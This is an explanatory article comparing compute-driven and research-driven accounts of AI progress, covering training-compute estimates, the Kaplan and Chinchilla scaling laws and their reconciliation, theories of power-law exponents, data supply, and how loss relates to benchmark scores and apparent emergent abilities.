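# Compute-driven and research-driven explanations of AI progress: scaling-law predictions compared with papers, patents and benchmark scores

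## The two explanations and the quantities they compare

The compute-driven and research-driven explanations of AI progress differ on why artificial intelligence systems, especially large language models, have become more capable. The compute-driven explanation holds that capability follows the amount of computation ("compute") developers use to train a system, and that new methods matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. The research-driven explanation holds that capability follows the ideas researchers have accumulated, and that compute is one input to finding them. Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form, but people disagree about whether compute or ideas mainly determine the rate of progress. The answer affects practical questions, such as whether a company short of chips can stay close to the leading developers, and what would happen to AI progress if spending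 on chips levelled off.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) to training compute. Among smaller models, they found that better methods mattered much more, including some common to the whole field and some private to one company. The relative importance of compute and methods depends on which models are examined, even within one dataset, and on what is measured.

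### Parameters, tokens, compute and scores

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

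Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting operations per token. The forward pass uses roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, uses about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

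6ND is only a rule of thumb. Among other things, it omits the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across the context, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. Under the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, this computation makes up about 5 percent of the forward pass for a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, and the amount per token rises in proportion to the length of the context. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND comes to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³.

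The rule needs an adjustment for some newer models, which use only part of their parameters for each token (a "mixture of experts"). *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would make the figure about thirty times larger. The rule also covers only the main text-prediction stage. It leaves out the compute used in post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, points out that developers publish too little about post-training compute to establish a reliable trend.

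A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token over a large body of text, so lower is better. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, parameters or data. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in efficiently allocated compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

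Most users care about whether a model can answer questions or write working programs, not about loss itself. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget.

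Supporters of either explanation can cite that result, which shows how hard the two are to separate. The gain came from a research finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. But the finding was about how to allocate compute, and the group reached it by training more than 400 models.

### How fast training compute has grown

In data running to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for models that ranked in the top ten by compute at their release grew faster, at 5.3 times a year over the whole period, but its growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020. Epoch AI summarizes these trends as growth of four to five times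 a year.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models fit the trend of compute growing four to five times a year. It puts GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth at that rate would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. The largest known training run it lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 1,700 times GPT-3's compute in a little over five years, or growth of about 4.3 times a year. These are mostly outside estimates, since many developers do not disclose how much compute they use for training.

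Three things multiplied together to produce this growth in the largest models since 2018. By Epoch AI's figures, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips each year, ran them about 1.5 times as long, and each chip became about 1.4 times as fast. (The product, about 3.6, falls a little short of the measured 4.2 because the records for the separate parts have gaps.)

### The bitter lesson and the age of research

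The best-known statement of the compute-driven explanation is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as though their compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem the obvious way to improve a system. This helps in the short run, he argues, but the price of computation keeps falling, and a more general method using much more compute soon overtakes the hand-built system.

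He supports this with four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks.

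Sutton argues in the essay that research matters, and that the research that lasts is the kind that lets a system use more compute. Self-play and the statistical models of speech were research results, and he singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The essay is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Sutton chose the cases, counted nothing, and did not look for hand-built ideas that survived. His "ultimate reason", cheaper computation, also explains only the smaller part of the recent growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training has been rising about 3.5 times a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly the observed fivefold annual growth in compute. Most of it comes from developers spending more money, and that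 increase in spending could stop in a way that falling prices would not.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar position. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said he still held the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he wrote down in 2017, and called it basically the same as Sutton's. He said that clever techniques do not matter very much and that only a few things do.

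Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a much-quoted version of the research-driven explanation, which has no single founding text, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Scaling appealed to companies, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. Adding data and compute to a known recipe gave a better model, whereas money put into research might yield nothing. He said the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", because the supply of text is running out and he does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

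Sutskever says the bottleneck in research changes over time. In the 1990s, people had good ideas but lacked the computing power to show that they worked. He thinks there is now enough compute to prove most ideas, and that ideas are scarce. He points out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had confirmed it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also granted that more compute helps in building the best possible system.

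Sutskever therefore claimed less than the headlines suggested. He credits scaling with the gains of 2020 to 2025, and two days after the first reports he added that current methods would keep delivering improvements but "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He also has a stake in the matter, since his company has raised far less money than its largest rivals and has to rely on ideas.

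Compute is also a direct input to research. Most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a large test will reveal the failure. A company that doubles its chips can train a bigger model and also test more ideas.

### One unit for both

Comparing the contributions of compute and research requires a common unit, usually compute. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match its performance. If the new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the gain is 3. Software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress, is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, through better algorithms or better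 data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used.

A laboratory might train one model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and another a year later with five times as much, 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second model uses methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, its effective compute is 3 × 1.5 × 10²⁴, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifteen times that of the first.

The multiplication separates the contribution of compute (a factor of five) from that of research (a factor of three) only if the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI stresses that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. With such a method, a company can record more "software progress" by training a bigger model, without any new idea.

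### What each explanation leads one to expect

If compute drives progress, benchmark scores should rise with training compute, and rise more slowly when compute growth slows. Two models trained with equal compute should score about the same, even if one is several years newer. Under this explanation, the number of papers and patents might grow quickly because the field is fashionable, or stay flat, without changing the scores much.

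If research drives progress, newer models should beat older ones by a wide margin at equal compute. Papers and patents record some of the ideas behind that improvement, so one would expect their numbers to grow along with capability. But these counts miss ideas that companies keep secret. Sutskever declined to describe his own ideas on the podcast, saying that researchers no longer discuss all of their ideas freely.

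The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the number of tokens of text it is trained on. It has one term for each, plus a constant for the error that no model can remove, and it applies to one family of methods. It has no term for researchers or publications, so it does not settle what to expect of papers. Comparing it with a count of papers requires an assumption about how research turns into capability.

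The conclusion can depend entirely on how much each paper is assumed to contribute. If a field produces 1,000 useful papers every year and each cuts the compute needed for a given result by 0.1 percent, a year's papers together cut it to about 37 percent of what it was. That is a software gain of 2.7 times a year, and it continues without any growth in the number of papers. But if good ideas get harder to find, so that each paper contributes half as much as one did the year before, the field must double its output every year to keep up the same pace. Both cases are compatible with the same scaling law, but a flat count of papers would be a serious problem for the research-driven explanation only in the second case.

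Two observations do not fit the simplest versions of these explanations. The numbers of AI papers and patents have grown far more slowly than training compute, which is a problem for using them to measure the research that drives progress. Benchmark scores have at times risen faster than training compute alone would predict, and the compute-driven explanation does not easily account for this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

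## What scaling laws predict about loss

To make a scaling law, researchers train a series of small models that differ in size or amount of training text, then plot the final loss of each with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie close to a straight line, the loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to compute (or parameters, or tokens) raised to a fixed negative power. The size of that power, called the exponent, determines how steeply the line falls. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. The researchers can then extend the line to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. This works only if the line stays straight beyond the measured range and the large model uses the same methods as the small ones.

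### The first large studies

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls with data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model for each one. Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had led people to expect 0.5 or 1. The exponent was smallest for language models that predict whole words, at 0.066, so halving their loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Halving the loss in image classification, where the exponent was 0.35, would take about seven times as many images.

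The same experiments also compared network designs, which research can improve. On the word task, two quite different designs had exponents that agreed to within about 1 percent. A better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues reported finding nothing that changed the exponent, but suggested that changes to the data might.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to transformers and to compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They measured exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Their most influential result in practice was that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, so a developer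 with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. By 2022 the largest dense language model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer with larger models, from 70 million parameters to more than 16 billion. They estimated the best split in three ways:

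- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

On any of these estimates, model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times as much text. The group predicted that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, though the group cautioned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which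 might have included some of the test passages. This was also their only comparison at that scale.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then gradually lower it, and Kaplan's group had used the same long decay schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found it mostly wrong. They reproduced Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs on two datasets.

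| Setup | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(Kaplan's own raw fit was 0.88. The 0.73 that became famous includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.)

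The corrections that mattered all have their largest effect on small models. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, understated compute by about 10 percent for the largest models and about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup was so long that small models had to train on extra text to complete it. With Kaplan's large batches, the smallest models received only a few hundred updates. These errors made small compute budgets appear to require more text than they did, so the best model size appeared to grow too fast as budgets increased.

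Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came to a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's group had left embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers, out of their parameter counts. The table is negligible in a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with around 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Chinchilla's formula, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

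The two explanations of the gap do not fully agree. Pearce and Song found that training schedules made little difference, while Porian and colleagues attribute more than half of the gap to warmup and tuning. But both support Chinchilla's split, and both trace the error to measurements on very small models. A counting choice that barely mattered for a billion-parameter model had led developers to misallocate compute for models a hundred times larger.

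### The formula and the best split

In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

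The best split for a given budget follows from C ≈ 6ND. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the model-size term and enlarges the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives the point where the two effects cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

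At the best N and D, A/N^α and B/D^β are both proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so their sum, the reducible loss, falls as the same power of C.

With Hoffmann's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70.

These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The researchers recovered 240 data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that the constants were wrong because the fitting program had averaged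 errors instead of summing them and had stopped too early.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Exponent of reducible loss in compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

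The refit gives a best size of about 73 billion parameters for Chinchilla's budget, close to the 70 billion Hoffmann's group chose. Some of its constants are still uncertain. B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293. The losses were read from colors, which limits the precision of each to about 0.01. The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. Both formulas account for more than 99 percent of the variation in one large set of runs. When fitted to only a small part of those runs, the combined formula had about a sixth of the error of Chinchilla's formula in the most distant extrapolations.

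The 34 percent cut from a tenfold increase in compute applies only to the reducible loss, whereas Kaplan's 11 percent applies to the whole loss, because Kaplan's formula for compute has no floor. The refit puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3 percent. Loss alone does not measure whether such a small change matters to someone using the model.

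### What steady gains cost

Under either set of constants, each equal percentage cut in reducible loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, reducible loss halves roughly every three years. If developers instead added one unit of compute each year, going from 1 unit to 10 would take nine years, and going from 10 to 100, for the same percentage cut, would take ninety. Even when compute grows exponentially, each absolute reduction in loss is smaller than the last, because the same percentage cut applies to a smaller remaining loss.

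The same arithmetic can express the value of research in compute. Under the refit, a new method that lowers the reducible loss by 10 percent has the same effect as using 1.8 times the compute. This multiple is the same at every scale if the method lowers the line without changing its slope, as better designs did in the Baidu experiments. A method that made the line steeper, called a scale-dependent innovation, would be worth more in larger training runs. If an old and a new method performed equally at 10²¹ FLOP, and the exponent was 0.178 for the old method and 0.20 for the new one, the new method's compute-equivalent gain would be about 2.3 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.5 at 10²⁷.

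### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast from a scaling law. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is right, the largest of these runs used at most 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI measured the small models' losses on internal code excluded from the training data, then fitted a power law with a minimum loss c, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

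That is a long way to extrapolate. According to the refit for ordinary text, ten thousand times the compute would remove about four-fifths of the reducible loss, so the forecast predicted a large change. But the evidence is a single run, reported by the company that trained the model, and the report shows the forecast's accuracy in a chart without giving a numerical error. It also omits the model's size, design and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

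The forecast gives the compute-driven explanation limited support, because compute was enough to predict the loss with the methods fixed. It does not show where those methods came from. OpenAI described developing training methods that behave predictably across scales as a core part of the project, and without that research the small runs might have been a poor basis for predicting the large run's loss.

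### Why the curve might be a power law

Whether research can make the line steeper depends on what produces it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose a geometric answer. Text and images contain many numbers, but the variation that matters for prediction may lie along far fewer independent directions. Call their number d. In this picture a network divides a d-dimensional space into small cells and makes a simple linear approximation within each one. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. The error of a linear approximation falls with the square of the cell's width, and the loss falls with the square of the error, so the loss drops by a factor of 16. The result is a power law, with

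α ≈ 4/d

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction that the exponent α is about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data, by training small networks to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs. The exponents matched well. The match was worse for language models. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. This does not refute the theory, which requires only that α be at least 4/d, but it leaves the measured exponent for language largely unexplained.

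If they are right, the exponent depends mainly on the data and the task. New designs would usually lower the line without changing its slope, which is what the Baidu group observed. Research could still make the line steeper by producing a network that represents the same data in fewer dimensions.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge, or skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill is useful on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), then after a model has learned n skills, the loss from the skills it lacks is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and loss falls as N^−α. A model can learn a skill only if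 it occurs some minimum number of times in the training text, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α.

In a toy problem with 500 subtasks, neural networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, loss on most tokens improved at several different model sizes instead of dropping at one, which suggests that most predictions draw on many skills. The formula for the data exponent also fits the corrected Chinchilla constants less well than the original ones. A parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of about 0.25. Hoffmann's 0.28 is fairly close to that, but the refit's 0.37 is higher than the parameter exponent, and the formula requires it to be lower.

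In the skills account, the exponent comes from how often each skill is useful in the training text. Researchers could then change the exponent by choosing or writing text in which rare skills occur more often. The training algorithm may also affect it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the link between a skill's frequency and the time needed to learn it holds only for the simplest algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. If a better algorithm let a model learn skills at a steady pace, the exponent for training steps would rise from α/(α+1) to α.

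Newer theory also uses the statistics of language. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived a scaling law for a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. They assumed only that a few words are very common and most are rare, and a limit on the model's width. Their curves closely matched experiments on real text, but they add that explanations from first principles remain limited even in simple settings. In these theories, data plays a large part in setting the exponent, but none has yet predicted the exponent of a large language model in advance.

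### The supply of text

Chinchilla's split made developers' models better and greatly increased their need for text. Since tokens should grow roughly with the square root of compute, compute that grows four to five times a year calls for about twice as much text every year. Hoffmann and colleagues projected the following requirements:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
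| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens if all the compute went into text prediction. Many developers use more text than this ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio is best only for lowering the loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model, trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

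If a developer ran out of new text but kept adding compute, the formula predicts that each increase would reduce loss by less. Under the refit, the data term makes up about 49 percent of the reducible loss at the best split, and with D fixed, a larger model can shrink only the other 51 percent. The first tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 28 percent, not far below the usual 34. The next would cut it by 18 percent, and the one after that by 10. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss only as much as a roughly 56-fold increase in compute would if there were enough text. These figures extrapolate from a formula fitted to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so the slowdown is more certain than its exact size.

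Kaplan and colleagues' compute law and data law contradict each other beyond roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Under their split of compute between model size and training text, the text grows so slowly that the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They wondered whether this point might mark the most that transformers could learn from language. GPT-4 probably used about twenty times that much compute. Chinchilla's split removes the contradiction because text grows faster than Kaplan's rule for avoiding overfitting requires, but developers then have to find the additional text.

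Training on the same text again is one remedy, but Chinchilla's formula does not cover it, because every model in Hoffmann's experiments finished training before going through its whole dataset once. Kaplan's data exponent is more informative here because it comes from large models trained on limited datasets until their loss on unseen text stopped improving. Even after repetition had stopped helping, ten times as much distinct text still lowered the loss by about 20 percent, so repetition did not fully substitute for new text. On the skills account, this may be because repeating text adds no new examples of skills that are too rare in it. By the same reasoning, synthetic text, which a model generates for use in training, would help if it contained correct examples of rare skills, but would add little if it repeated what was already common.

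Text quality can also change the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that with better data the best split of compute shifts toward larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. A scaling law therefore describes one body of text and one set of methods, and research into data can change its predictions even when compute does not grow. All of these laws concern the main text-prediction stage of training, and reinforcement learning requires separate measurements.

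## From loss to benchmark scores

Loss falls even when a model improves only slightly. If a model raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.05 to 0.10, its loss on that token falls from 3.0 to 2.3, although it would still usually pick something else. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a smooth fall in loss can appear in a test score as a flat line, a sudden jump or an S-curve.

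### A task of ten steps

When a ten-step calculation counts as correct only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right with probability p solves it with probability p¹⁰, assuming errors in different steps are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 19.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
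| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the share of problems solved rises more than eightfold. Raising per-step accuracy by one percentage point adds 1.4 points to the score at 80 percent accuracy and 8.7 points at 98 percent. Below the range of the table, the score barely changes. A model that gets half of its steps right solves about one problem in a thousand, so on a test of 100 problems it will most likely score zero and appear unable to do the task.

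Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way, because a model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Raising that probability from 5 to 40 percent earns nothing if a wrong option has 45 percent. The score on a single question therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct option overtakes the others. But a benchmark contains easy and hard questions, which models start to get right at different levels of ability, so its average score usually follows an S-curve.

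Researchers often describe this curve with the logistic formula. If y is the share of correct answers, the odds are y/(1 − y), and the formula makes the logarithm of the odds (the logit) a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀ C

Mertens and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found that b was 0.79 after controlling for developer and release period, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 2 percent to about 4 percent, 50 percent to about 69 percent, and 90 percent to about 95 percent. Scores on a benchmark can therefore barely change for years and then rise quickly, even if compute and methods keep advancing at the same rate.

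### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 many researchers took such jumps as a sign that large models gain abilities that small ones lack. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

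Wei and colleagues' survey includes an example that favors the compute explanation and another that favors research. In the Word in Context test, which asks about the meaning of a word in different sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design like GPT-3's, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the other example, training on written instructions harmed one family's models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only the much larger ones, but a second group later got the benefit from smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that better data or methods could change the scale at which an ability appears.

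A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Their model generalizes the ten-step calculation. If the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law, the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly, and the probability of getting L tokens right is roughly that probability raised to the power L. (This assumes that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is not really true.) They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scored by exact match, the models improved abruptly on the longer answers. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. More test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

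"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Wei's group had drawn on. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. This is weaker evidence that the metrics caused the apparent jumps if most of the tasks used those metrics anyway. A more direct test rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks where their performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

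After this reply, a jump in a score is no longer good evidence of a jump inside the model. Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance. Their practical claim holds up better, because the loss did not let them predict the scale at which the score would start to rise, and someone who needs a sum still can't use an answer with one wrong digit.

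The scoring rule also does not explain how fast some scores rose. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, reducible loss falls by 34 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. If loss on each step of the ten-step task fell only that fast, raising accuracy per step from 80 to 99 percent would take nearly 40 million times as much compute, and the score would climb slowly throughout. The jumps in Wei's collection happened over far smaller ranges of compute, so loss on those tasks must have fallen much faster than average loss on text. This is expected if models learn particular skills quickly once they reach a certain size. All-or-nothing scoring then exaggerated the rise.

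### Predicting scores from loss

The two-stage method first predicts a model's loss from its compute, then converts the loss into a score with a second fitted curve. It is attractive because models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tend to get similar scores when their losses are equal. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, studied the method with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A typical second-stage formula is

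y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. In the ten-step task at 90 percent per step, a forecast of the loss per step that is 10 percent too high or too low changes the predicted score from 35 percent to 31 or 39.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre's study and found that only 18 (39 percent) followed a clean trend. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising abruptly. These failures all occur in the second stage, predicting scores from loss, so a perfect forecast of loss would not have prevented them.

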